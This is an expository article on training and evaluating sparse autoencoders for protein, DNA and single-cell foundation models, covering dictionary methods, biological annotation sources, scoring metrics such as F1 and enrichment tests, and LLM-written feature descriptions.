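# Sparse autoencoders on protein, genomic and single-cell models

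## The models and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a pattern of activity whose strength changes from one piece of input to the next. Researchers hope that a single feature will often match a single concept, which the larger network's own neurons seldom do. The method comes from work on language models. Since late 2024 researchers have also used it on models trained on proteins, DNA and the gene expression of single cells.

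DNA is a long chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Many genes are stretches of DNA that encode a protein, which is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape and does a job in the cell. Most cells of a body carry the same DNA; a neuron differs from a liver cell largely in which genes it expresses (copies into RNA) and how much. Biologists have spent decades recording what particular genes, stretches of DNA and residues (the amino acids at particular positions in a protein) do. These records make biological models attractive to study, because anyone who finds a feature in a protein model can look up whether the residues where it is active are, for instance, known binding sites, while language-model researchers rarely have such a record to consult.

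### Tokens and the models trained on them

Each of these models takes in a sequence of tokens, the units into which the data is divided, and was trained to predict something missing from that sequence. In a protein language model, each token is one of about 20 amino acids, so a protein of 300 residues becomes 300 tokens. In a genomic language model, each token is a nucleotide or a short string of nucleotides. A single-cell foundation model takes a whole cell as its sequence, usually with one token per gene and some indication of how strongly the cell expresses that gene.

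Much of the SAE work on proteins uses the Evolutionary Scale Modeling (ESM) family, which began at Facebook. Facebook's model card lists six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million parameters in 6 layers to 15 billion in 48. ESM-2 was trained by masked prediction, in which the model predicts hidden amino acids from the residues on both sides. The training data contains only sequences, with no structures or function labels. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) puts the training data at a trillion tokens for ESM-2 and 6.2 trillion for its successor, ESMC.

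Biohub, a research organisation in California, released ESMC in May 2026 together with a structure predictor and an atlas of proteins (Biohub, 2026). Biohub's *ESMC* model card lists three sizes: 300 million parameters in 30 layers, 600 million in 36 and 6 billion in 80. The training objective is again masked prediction. Much of the data is metagenomic, meaning that laboratories sequenced it directly from environmental samples without first isolating the organisms. Metagenomic sequences made up 64% of the data in the first million training steps and 37.5% in the last half-million. Many come from organisms nobody has studied, so the training data covers far more proteins than the curated databases describe.

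The central DNA model is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life* *with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides, and one with 40 billion, trained on 9.3 trillion. Each nucleotide is a token, and the model predicts the next one from those before it, over a window of up to a million tokens. The training loss gives errors in repetitive DNA a tenth of the usual weight, because repeats fill much of many genomes and would otherwise dominate the loss. As a precaution against misuse, the developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) out of the training data. As a result, Evo 2 does poorly on these viruses, and its features are unlikely to describe them well.

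Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, relies mainly on convolutions, which combine each position with its predecessors through a learned filter. Transformers instead use attention, which compares every position with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length. *Transformer models in genomics* covers other genomic models that replace or supplement attention for this reason. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of convolution: short filters of about 7 positions, medium ones of about 128, and long ones that span the entire sequence. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and only five attention operators. In a test at that size, after 400 billion nucleotides of training, the mixed design reached a perplexity of 2.83, against 3.09 for a design that used only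 attention. Perplexity is the effective number of options left open at each step. Random guessing among the four nucleotides would score 4, so a score of 2.83 means that even a good model of DNA remains quite uncertain about the next nucleotide.

Nucleotide Transformer, the other relevant genomic model, is a pure transformer trained by masked prediction. Its tokens are 6-mers, strings of six nucleotides, of which there are 4⁶ = 4,096. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* tested the version with 500 million parameters, which has 24 layers and covers about 10,000 nucleotides in 1,671 tokens. Longer tokens let a model cover longer stretches with the same computation, but they locate features less precisely, because an SAE on this model assigns one set of strengths to six nucleotides at once. An SAE on Evo 2 can distinguish the last base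 of an exon (a part of a gene that stays in the finished RNA) from the base after it.

Gene expression data has no natural reading order, and the two main single-cell models handle this differently. Geneformer takes a list of a cell's genes, ranked by how strongly the cell expresses each one relative to that gene's typical level. A gene's position in the list replaces its expression value. scGPT instead pairs each gene's token with an expression value, binned so that cells measured at different depths are comparable. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares an 18-layer Geneformer with 316 million parameters to a 12-layer scGPT trained on 33 million cells. Geneformer, like ESM-2, learned to predict masked tokens, which in its case are genes, although the paper lists its objective as next-token prediction. scGPT learned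 to predict hidden expression values.

### Activations and superposition

On its way into any of these models each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers: 320 of them in the smallest ESM-2, 4,096 in Evo 2 7B. Each layer then computes an update and adds it on,

x(after the layer) = x(before the layer) + update.

The running sum is called the residual stream. Most SAEs take as input its value for one token at one layer, the activation x. Evo 2 uses convolutions but also has a residual stream, so the same method applies.

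An activation carries context as well as the identity of its token. A cysteine bonded to another cysteine and one that binds a zinc ion enter ESM-2 as the same token, but their activations can differ substantially by the middle layers. ESM-2's activation at a residue can depend on the whole protein. Evo 2 is trained to predict the next nucleotide, so its activation at each position depends only on the sequence up to that point. An Evo 2 feature for the start of a gene therefore has to detect it without information from the rest of the gene.

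Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set out the usual two-part explanation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 320 dimensions can hold only 320 mutually perpendicular directions, but a great many more nearly perpendicular ones. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so this works only when few concepts are present at once. Older tools such as principal component analysis cannot undo superposition, because they return at most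 as many directions as there are dimensions.

Both parts remain hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is true of networks or merely a useful way to think about them, and the size of a dictionary cannot settle the question. Kendiukhov trained one SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers, counted 82,525 live features in all (those active at least once in a held-out sample), and concluded that the model represents at least that many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions. But that count follows almost entirely from the chosen dictionary size. Each dictionary had 4,608 entries, for a total of 82,944, and all but 419 were live. Each dictionary also describes a different layer's space, so the total does not measure how many concepts the model represents in any one 1,152-dimensional space.

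A second argument in the same paper is that 99.8% of the features do not align with any of a layer's 50 main axes of variation. This is also weak evidence, because a feature counted as aligned only if its cosine with an axis was above 0.7. A random direction in 1,152 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given axis, so nearly any set of directions would count as "invisible" to those axes.

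### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and dᵢ, the i-th column of D, is the direction that belongs to feature i. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. In the plainest version it is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many activations to minimise a loss such as

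L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Training uses no biological labels. If an SAE learns a feature for zinc-binding sites, it does so from activations alone, and researchers name the feature afterwards.

Three features in a space of two dimensions are enough to see the mechanism. Let their directions lie at 120 degrees to one another:

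d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose the second concept is present with strength 2, so the activation is 2d₂ = (−1, √3). An encoder with these three directions as its rows and no offset computes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the second feature stays active, at strength 2, and the decoder returns 2d₂, an exact reconstruction. Neither coordinate alone identifies the concept, because the first would also be −1 if the third concept were present at strength 2, and the second responds to both concepts, with opposite signs.

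The encoder in this example fails when concepts occur together. If the first and second concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2). The dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the encoder activates the right two features at half their strength, and the reconstruction is half the correct length. If all three concepts are present at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), and nothing can recover them. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room, but the method still depends on concepts being rare.

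### Ways of enforcing sparsity

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks correct features along with spurious ones. In the same example, if the activation is 2d₂ and only the second feature is active, with strength f, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the best strength is 1.8, although the true strength is 2.

TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths at each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly sets the number of active features. But every token gets the same number, whether it sits in a catalytic site or an unremarkable stretch. BatchTopK instead pools a batch of B tokens and keeps the kB largest strengths among them, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues used k = 64 and batches of 16,384 tokens, which kept about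 a million of the more than 500 million strengths in each batch. *Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, which trained these SAEs with the Arc Institute, reports that BatchTopK gave a lower loss than ReLU and features that looked equally crisp.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, train several nested dictionaries together, for instance the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000, and all 16,000. The loss sums the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, so the early features have to give a passable reconstruction on their own. This favours broad concepts in the early features, and the later ones fill in detail. The design addresses a known fault of large dictionaries, which tend to split a general feature into many narrow ones or let a narrow feature replace the general one on some inputs. For example, a protein researcher looking for a single feature for kinases, a large family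 of enzymes, might find forty features for subfamilies instead.

Some features also go dead, meaning they stop responding to any input. Brixi and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million inputs without activity, and they add a second loss term that trains dead features on the error the live ones leave.

Studies vary widely in how much the autoencoder expands the model's activations. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), the first study in the table, covered the smallest ESM-2 and expanded each activation about thirtyfold, while Kendiukhov used a factor of four.

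| Model and layers | Numbers in an activation | Features in each dictionary | Active features per token | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 8M, all 6 layers | 320 | about 10,000 | varies (L1 penalty) | Simon and Zou |
| Evo 2 7B, layer 26 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 64 on average | Brixi and colleagues |
| Geneformer 316M, all 18 layers | 1,152 | 4,608 | 32 | Kendiukhov |
| scGPT, all 12 layers | 512 | 2,048 | 32 | Kendiukhov |

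Biohub has released SAEs for every layer of the largest ESMC model, including one for layer 60 with 16,384 features and k = 64. These numbers don't follow from theory. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes a search over 31 configurations on the same layer of Evo 2, with k from 4 to 128 and a loss that combines TopK with an L1 penalty and two further terms. Researchers also have to choose the layer. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers of Evo 2 and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection. That is a sensible way to explore, but the published features therefore come from a favourable layer and are weak evidence about a typical one.

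### Where the method came from

In the 1990s neuroscientists used sparse coding to explain how the visual cortex might represent images. Its use in interpretability began with work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that small artificial networks do this when the features are rarely active together. In 2023 two groups, Cunningham and colleagues and an Anthropic team around Trenton Bricken, trained SAEs on small language models and found the features easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI used TopK, a technique from 2013, to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. BatchTopK followed that year, as did the transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates what a layer computes instead of rebuilding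 its activations. Simon and Zou applied SAEs to ESM-2 in late 2024, and Brixi and colleagues applied them to Evo 2 in February 2025, as doubts about the method's value in language models were growing.

The two-dimensional example shows one reason to doubt that an SAE's features match the model's concepts. If the first and second concepts often occur together, an SAE with room for a fourth direction, d₄ = (1/2, √3/2), can reconstruct the pair exactly with one active feature at strength 1 instead of two. This halves the L1 penalty, so training favors the fourth feature, even though the model that produced the activations had only three concepts. A low loss therefore shows that a dictionary describes the activations economically, but not that its features are the concepts the model works with. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has an independent list of concepts to compare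 with. Biologists have at least part of such a list, which they compiled without reference to any of the protein, genomic or single-cell models. Do SAEs find what these models have learned, and can we use biological knowledge to check?

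## Biological ground truth and how a feature is scored against it

Checking a feature against biology requires a list of facts and a rule for measuring how well the feature agrees with them. Weaknesses in either can make a poor match look good. Biologists established some of the facts by experiment but inferred many more from patterns in sequences, and protein and DNA models learn those same patterns.

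### Where the labels come from

Laboratory measurements are the most independent source of ground truth. In a CRISPRi experiment, researchers suppress one chosen gene and measure how the expression of other genes changes. Structural biologists can determine a protein's shape from how its crystals scatter X-rays, and the solved structure can show directly which residues hold a zinc ion. However, gene suppression is often incomplete, and a crystal may trap a protein in a shape it rarely takes in the cell. Limited coverage is a larger problem than these errors. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* counts only about 350 motifs as of 2025 in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, a collection of short functional patterns in proteins.

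Protein features are usually scored against Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. Its curators read the literature and record what each protein does and which residues are involved. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) list 576,073 entries, which cite 314,855 references. But not every annotation comes from an experiment on the protein in question. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe the entries as a mixture of experimentally verified and computationally predicted information that a curator has evaluated. Course material from Expasy (2022) shows curators copying annotations from a well-studied protein to relatives with similar sequences, such as from a human protein to its mouse counterpart.

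Most Swiss-Prot entries probably have residue labels copied in this way from related proteins, though the exact share is hard to determine. In the 2026 release, 21.2% of entries have evidence at the protein level, while 66.9% rest on homology, meaning common ancestry inferred from similar sequences. These categories describe the evidence that a protein exists, not the evidence for each annotation, but a protein that nobody has detected is unlikely to have experimentally mapped binding sites.

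InterPro combines a dozen databases of "signatures", which are statistical models or text patterns built from known members of a protein family. A new sequence that matches a signature receives the family's label. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024) report in *InterPro* that 81.8% of UniProt's 246 million sequences match at least one entry. Curators inspect each signature and remove false matches before adding the signature to InterPro, but nobody has tested most of the proteins it labels. InterPro also contains 3,887 entries that its staff generated with language models and marked as such.

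AlphaFold structures belong in the same group. They are often accurate to within an ångström or two, but AlphaFold predicts them from a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences.

In practice, databases mix these grades. According to *UniProt and Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics*, a residue label in UniProt may come from a curated experiment, a large-scale dataset or one of InterPro's member databases. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions that supplies many of the gene sets for single-cell work, has the same problem. Gene Ontology's *Inferred from Sequence Model (ISM)* allows a curator to assign a function because the sequence matches an InterPro model, and EMBL-EBI lists a pipeline that automatically converts InterPro matches into Gene Ontology terms. If a feature agrees with both InterPro and the Gene Ontology, the same inference may therefore have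 been counted twice. Studies of gene regulation often use TRRUST instead, a literature-based database that has its own flaws.

### When labels and features share a source

Zinc fingers show how scoring a feature against labels can become circular. Biologists aligned the known examples, saw cysteines and histidines at regular spacings, and turned the pattern into a signature. They then used the signature to label thousands of other proteins. ESM-2 was trained on many of the same proteins and had to predict hidden cysteines from the rest of the pattern. An SAE feature that detects these cysteines will score well against the labels, whether or not each protein binds zinc.

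Such a score still shows that the SAE isolated a conserved pattern that ESM-2 had learned from raw sequences. But it cannot show that the feature tracks zinc binding rather than the pattern, because the two differ only in proteins whose labels are unreliable. These proteins either kept the pattern but lost the function, or bind zinc with an unusual arrangement of residues.

Language models now write some of the labels too. According to Bateman and colleagues, UniProt has used ProtNLM, a Google model, to name more than 28 million proteins that it previously listed as uncharacterised. Google pre-trained ProtNLM on UniRef50, a set of protein sequences also used to train ESM-2. A match between an ESM-2 feature and one of these names would mostly show that two models trained on similar data had learned similar things. The names are in UniProt's unreviewed section, so studies that use only Swiss-Prot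 avoid this problem.

Missing labels, by contrast, make good features look worse. In UniProt, about 17% of curated proteins have annotated metal-binding residues, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones. When UniProt invited researchers to predict the missing sites, every submission had a high rate of false positives. Simon and Zou found a feature, f/939, that marks one conserved residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. One protein that strongly activated the feature had no Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot, so it counted as an error, although its InterPro entry lists the motif. The label is probably missing. However, InterPro also works by matching patterns, so the agreement confirms that the sequence fits the pattern, not that the enzyme has the expected function.

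Filtering annotations by evidence would partly solve this problem. UniProt attaches a code to each annotation that records the kind of evidence behind it, and *Interactive Analysis of Functional Residues in Protein Families* describes a tool that keeps only Swiss-Prot sites with the code for experimental evidence. Simon and Zou don't describe such a filter. Adding one would leave considerably fewer labels and favour well-studied organisms, but an equally good score on the remaining sites would be much better evidence.

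### The F1 score

The standard measure of agreement between a feature and a label is the F1 score. It treats the feature as a detector: above some threshold the feature is on, and each residue where it is on either has the label (a true positive, TP) or does not (a false positive, FP). Labelled residues where the feature is off are false negatives (FN). Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

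F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. A detector with precision 1 and recall 0.01 has an F1 of about 0.02, whereas the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

Simon and Zou scaled each feature so that its highest activity across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1, then tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8 and kept the one with the best F1. They compared every feature with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and soon ran into a mismatch of scale. Feature f/7653 is active on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test set contained 45 of these proteins, and the feature found the right two residues in every one and was never active elsewhere. Its precision is therefore 1. But Swiss-Prot labels the entire domain (a section of a protein that folds as a unit), which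 here is nearly 200 residues long, so the recall is only 0.011 and

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 / (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02.

This measure gives a very low score to f/7653, a feature that appears to detect tyrosine recombinases perfectly. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature is active at any residue inside it, and still calculated precision by residue. f/7653 finds all 45 domains, which raises its recall and F1 to 1.

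The adjustment solves a real problem, but recall now counts domains while precision still counts residues. One correct residue is enough to find a domain of 300, so a feature gains no recall by covering the rest, and activity outside the domain lowers its precision. The score therefore favours narrow features, which then receive broad labels. A feature that responds only to one conserved glycine in every kinase would get a perfect score for "protein kinase domain", though "a particular glycine in kinases" would be a better description. The adjustment changes nothing for a label that covers a single residue, such as an active site, so the same F1 can reflect quite different degrees of overlap for different labels.

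The usual threshold for a match is also less strict than it looks. Simon and Zou count a feature as matching a concept if its F1 is above 0.5. If recall is 1, which the adjustment makes much easier to reach, a precision just over one third is enough (2 × ⅓ × 1 / (⅓ + 1) = 0.5), so nearly two thirds of the residues where the feature is active can lie outside the concept. Three of their features are labelled "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel", a type of barrel-shaped protein in bacterial outer membranes. One, with an F1 of 0.998, is specific to these receptors. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels in general. All three count as matches, so the number of matching features, InterPLM's headline result, includes features for broader or narrower concepts as well as exact matches.

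### The enrichment test

Single-cell models have one token per gene, so researchers usually characterise a feature by the genes on which it is most active and then look for a shared pathway or function. Suppose that 3 of a feature's 20 top genes belong to a pathway of 200 genes, out of 20,000 genes in all. Twenty genes drawn at random would include 20 × 200 / 20,000 = 0.2 pathway genes on average, so three is a 15-fold enrichment. The probability of drawing at least k pathway genes by chance is

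P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, i) × C(19,800, 20 − i) / C(20,000, 20), summed over i from k to 20,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 18% for at least one gene, 1.7% for at least two, 0.1% for at least three and 0.004% for at least four. Three genes would therefore look highly significant in a single test.

A statistically significant match can still be a poor description of the feature. Seventeen of the 20 top genes are outside the pathway, and the feature misses 197 of the pathway's members. As a pathway detector, it would have a precision of 0.15, a recall of 0.015 and an F1 of about 0.03.

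The result also depends on the background set of genes. If the cells express only 5,000 genes, of which 150 belong to the pathway, a random draw of 20 contains 0.6 pathway genes on average, and the probability of three or more rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Genes that the cells do not express could never have been among the feature's top genes, so including them makes the enrichment look more surprising than it is.

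### Many tests, many features and related proteins

Researchers test many features against many pathways, so some will match by chance. A random list of 20 genes has a 63% chance of sharing three genes with at least one of 1,000 independent pathways of this size. Testing all 4,608 features in one of Kendiukhov's Geneformer dictionaries against those pathways would take 4.6 million tests and produce more than 4,000 spurious matches at the 0.1% level.

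Most studies handle this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05.

Every test up to that rank counts as significant, and no more than 5% of these discoveries should be false on average. If 1% of the 4.6 million tests pass, the cut-off is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. An overlap of three genes (p ≈ 0.001) no longer qualifies, but four (p ≈ 0.00004) would. The procedure limits the share of matches that are due entirely to chance, but the real matches can still be weak.

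Choosing the best feature for each concept creates a similar problem. One layer of InterPLM has 10,240 features, so testing them all against 433 concepts at five thresholds produces about 22 million scores. If a useless feature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring well on a given concept, about ten would do so, and a researcher who reported only the best one would seem to have found a feature for every concept. To guard against this, Simon and Zou choose feature–concept pairs on one set of 25,000 proteins and count only those that also have an F1 above 0.5 on a second set of the same size, which should remove most of the pairs that scored well by chance.

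But they assigned proteins to the two sets at random, and proteins come in families. If the human version of a protein is in one set and the mouse version is in the other, their sequences may be nearly identical, so a feature that matches one will match the other. The label may also be a copy, because curators transfer annotations between related proteins. In that case the second set does not independently confirm the match.

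A better approach is to group proteins by similarity before sampling. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, clustered Swiss-Prot sequences with at least 30% identity over most of their length and took at most one protein from each cluster. This stops large families from dominating a sample. The sample can still contain relatives, because proteins below 30% identity can share an ancestor and a fold.

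### Geometry as a source of labels

Setlur and colleagues wanted labels that depend less on databases. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on layers 2, 4 and 6 of the smallest ESM-2, then tried to predict where each feature is active from the shape of the protein around each residue. They defined shape as the path of the backbone through the alpha carbons (one central carbon atom per residue) in AlphaFold's predicted structure.

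For each residue, the researchers took a window of 21 residues and computed 44 numbers. Most measure how sharply the backbone bends and twists, how flat it is, and how many residues from elsewhere in the chain lie within 8 or 12 ångströms. Five give the proportions of broad amino-acid types, such as hydrophobic or charged. For each feature, they trained a separate classifier, made of 80 small decision trees, to pick out the residues where the feature was most active, defined as the top fifth of its non-zero activations. For comparison, they also tried to explain each feature with InterPro labels, short sequence motifs, and simple positions such as "in the first 20 residues" or "in the middle third".

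The study scored the classifiers by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Each classifier ranks residues from most to least likely to be active. Recall rises and precision usually falls as one moves down the ranking, and PR-AUC is the average precision over that range of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of residues that are active. That share was about 1%, and the median score under the null was 0.007.

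To test for significance, the researchers shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times, recomputed the score each time, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They call a feature "annotated" if its score under any method is significantly higher than its shuffled scores at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

| Layer | Annotated by any method | Annotated by geometry | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.3 | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.6 |
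|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.5% | 84.4% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 92.8% | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

The coverage figures mean only that nearly every feature has some relationship to local shape. A classifier with a PR-AUC of 0.03 would be several times better than chance and still almost useless for predicting where a feature is active. Even in layer 4, fewer than one in five geometrically annotated features have a PR-AUC above 0.3, the range Setlur and colleagues concentrate on. By the same standard, position in the sequence alone annotates between 62% and 79% of features, yet few people would accept "slightly more common in the middle third" as an explanation of a feature.

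The shuffled null is also a rather weak test. Shuffling scatters a feature that was active on ten residues in a row, while curvature and contact density still change gradually along the chain. Two smooth patterns line up by chance more often than a smooth one and a scattered one. Sliding each feature's whole pattern along the protein would be a stricter test, because it keeps the runs intact. A check for a different weakness, retraining the classifiers on the shuffled labels in layer 4, removed only about 0.3% of the significant features.

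These dictionaries are also not very sparse, which is another reason for caution. On average, 335, 252 and 727 features are active per residue in layers 2, 4 and 6, while the activation has only 320 dimensions. The number of active features exceeds the number of dimensions in layers 2 and 6, which weakens the case for treating each feature as a separate concept.

For the strongest matches in layer 4, those with a PR-AUC above 0.3, the classifiers relied mainly on backbone geometry and little on amino-acid types. Geometry can also separate features that InterPro gives the same label. Four features in layer 4 share the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but they are active on different parts of the domain, such as one stretch of a helix-rich region or the links between two such regions. All four had a PR-AUC above 0.65. Domain-adjusted recall misses these differences because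 a feature needs to be active on only one residue inside a domain to count as finding it.

Of all features that share InterPro labels, the researchers counted 59% to 78% per layer as geometrically distinguishable. They judged this by comparing which of the 44 numbers each classifier relied on. This measure is fragile because many of the numbers are closely related, so two classifiers can use different ones to capture the same shape.

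Using AlphaFold's structures raises the circularity problem again, since both AlphaFold and ESM-2 learn from how related sequences vary. The researchers repeated the scoring on seven proteins with experimentally solved structures, and no PR-AUC changed by more than about 0.03. For six of the seven, though, AlphaFold's structure was within 1.6 ångströms of the solved one, so the scores should be similar anyway. The check suggests that errors in AlphaFold's predictions do not explain the results, but it cannot rule out that geometry is a proxy for a sequence pattern that the simple motif search missed.

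Few of the classifiers carried over to unfamiliar proteins. On 50,000 families of metagenomic proteins, which mostly lack annotations, between 1.7% and 4.1% of the features in each layer had a median PR-AUC above 0.5. That is still a useful number of candidates, 376 in layer 4 and 420 in layer 6, for describing proteins about which little else is known.

Finally, the researchers tested whether these features affect the model's structural predictions. ESM-2 8M can produce a contact map, which gives the probability that each pair of residues lies close together in the folded protein, but it does not predict full structures. Feature f/373 in layer 4 is associated with contacts between residues far apart in the sequence. The researchers weakened it in steps, from no change to complete removal, in the 20 proteins where it was most active, and the predicted contacts between distant residues changed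 roughly in proportion. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this change. The main text reports fewer contacts between residues 13 to 48 positions apart, while a figure caption reports more between those 25 to 48 apart.

In a larger experiment, the researchers set the top 200 features to zero across 947 proteins and did the same with control features that were active about equally often. The paper reports that "a significant proportion" of the top features shifted their target property more than the controls did. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect on the output. But they call it preliminary, and they tested only the top 200 features, whereas the coverage figures describe thousands.

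### Descriptions written by language models

Databases leave most features unexplained. In InterPLM, Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the features in any layer. An expert can inspect unexplained features one by one, as in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, but this is slow, and that paper suggests using language models instead.

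Simon and Zou had already tried this on 1,200 randomly chosen features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scored the descriptions by how well they predict activity:

1. For each feature, they picked about 40 proteins that ranged from no activity to the maximum. Claude received a table with each protein's highest activity, the positions and amino acids involved, and Swiss-Prot information such as its name, family and function.
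2. Claude wrote a description of what activates the feature, along with a one-sentence summary.
3. In a separate request, Claude received the description and the Swiss-Prot information for a new set of proteins, without their activity, and predicted the highest activity in each.
4. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

The median correlation was 0.72, so a typical description accounts for about half of the variation between proteins. The correlation was 0.98 for the Nudix box feature. It was nearly unrelated to how well a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11). Simon and Zou conclude that descriptions can work even for features that the annotations don't capture.

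That conclusion is probably too generous. Claude predicted one number per protein, so it never had to locate the activity within the protein. It also saw each protein's name and family, so a description that amounted to "active in glycosyltransferases" could score well even if the feature responded only to one particular loop in these enzymes. Feature f/8386, which responds to a structural motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in otherwise unrelated proteins, was harder to predict. The new proteins were also chosen to cover the full range of activity. In a random sample, most proteins would have little or no activity, so a description could produce many more false positives.

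A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be incoherent or the description may be bad. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) separated these possibilities in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied an SAE with 2,048 features for the 20th layer of Boltz-1, an open-source structure predictor similar to AlphaFold 3. They first used an intruder test, which requires no description of the feature. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to pick the odd one out of five stretches of 33 residues. Four were centred on places where the feature was active, and one was chosen for a different feature. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

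Of 141 features, 17 passed with an accuracy of at least 50%. The test took 5,640 requests and cost $28.76, or about $0.20 per feature tested and $1.69 per feature that passed. At the same cost per tested feature, testing the full dictionary would cost about $420, and testing one with 32,768 features, like Evo 2's, would cost about $6,700. A well-funded laboratory could afford this, but testing more layers or models, or repeating runs, would multiply the cost.

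To save money, Jedryszek and Crook tried testing only features that reappeared in SAEs trained from different random starting points. This cut the cost per passing feature to $0.33 but missed 8 of the 17 passing features. It also discarded four of the five features they had linked to functional sites, including all those for zinc binding. A simpler filter worked better. It kept the 25 features for which at least half of the active residues were the same amino acid. These included 14 of the 17 passing features, and the filter required no extra SAEs.

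The simple filter worked so well partly because of a weakness in the test. A rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and passed 16 of the same 17 features. Claude's accuracy fell to 15%, no better than guessing, in the 150 trials where the intruder had the same dominant amino acid as the real examples. The test therefore identified features that respond to a consistent amino acid, but gave little evidence that Claude recognised anything about structure or function.

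An earlier version had failed because of a short output limit and a fault in the code that read the answers. Claude scored 17% on 20 features that each detect a single amino acid when limited to 16 output tokens, and 97% when allowed 512. Without these easy cases as a check, the researchers could have concluded that the features were uninterpretable.

Claude had written a description of every passing feature, usually naming an amino acid and a context, such as "cysteine in zinc-coordinating motifs". The researchers then checked each part against annotations. All 17 claims about amino acids held, which is expected because Claude had seen the highlighted residues. Of the 16 claims about context, 11 held. One that failed described a feature as active on prolines at structural boundaries, but the feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines. Two other failures rest on too few residues to be conclusive.

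A feature's score also depends on which residues it is compared against. One feature responds to the histidine in the His-Arg-Asp motif of kinases. Its activity is concentrated 4,516-fold at this site compared with all residues, but only 114-fold compared with histidines alone, because most of the first figure comes from its preference for histidines in general. Jedryszek and Crook used the second comparison throughout, which is a fairer test of whether a description gets the context right.

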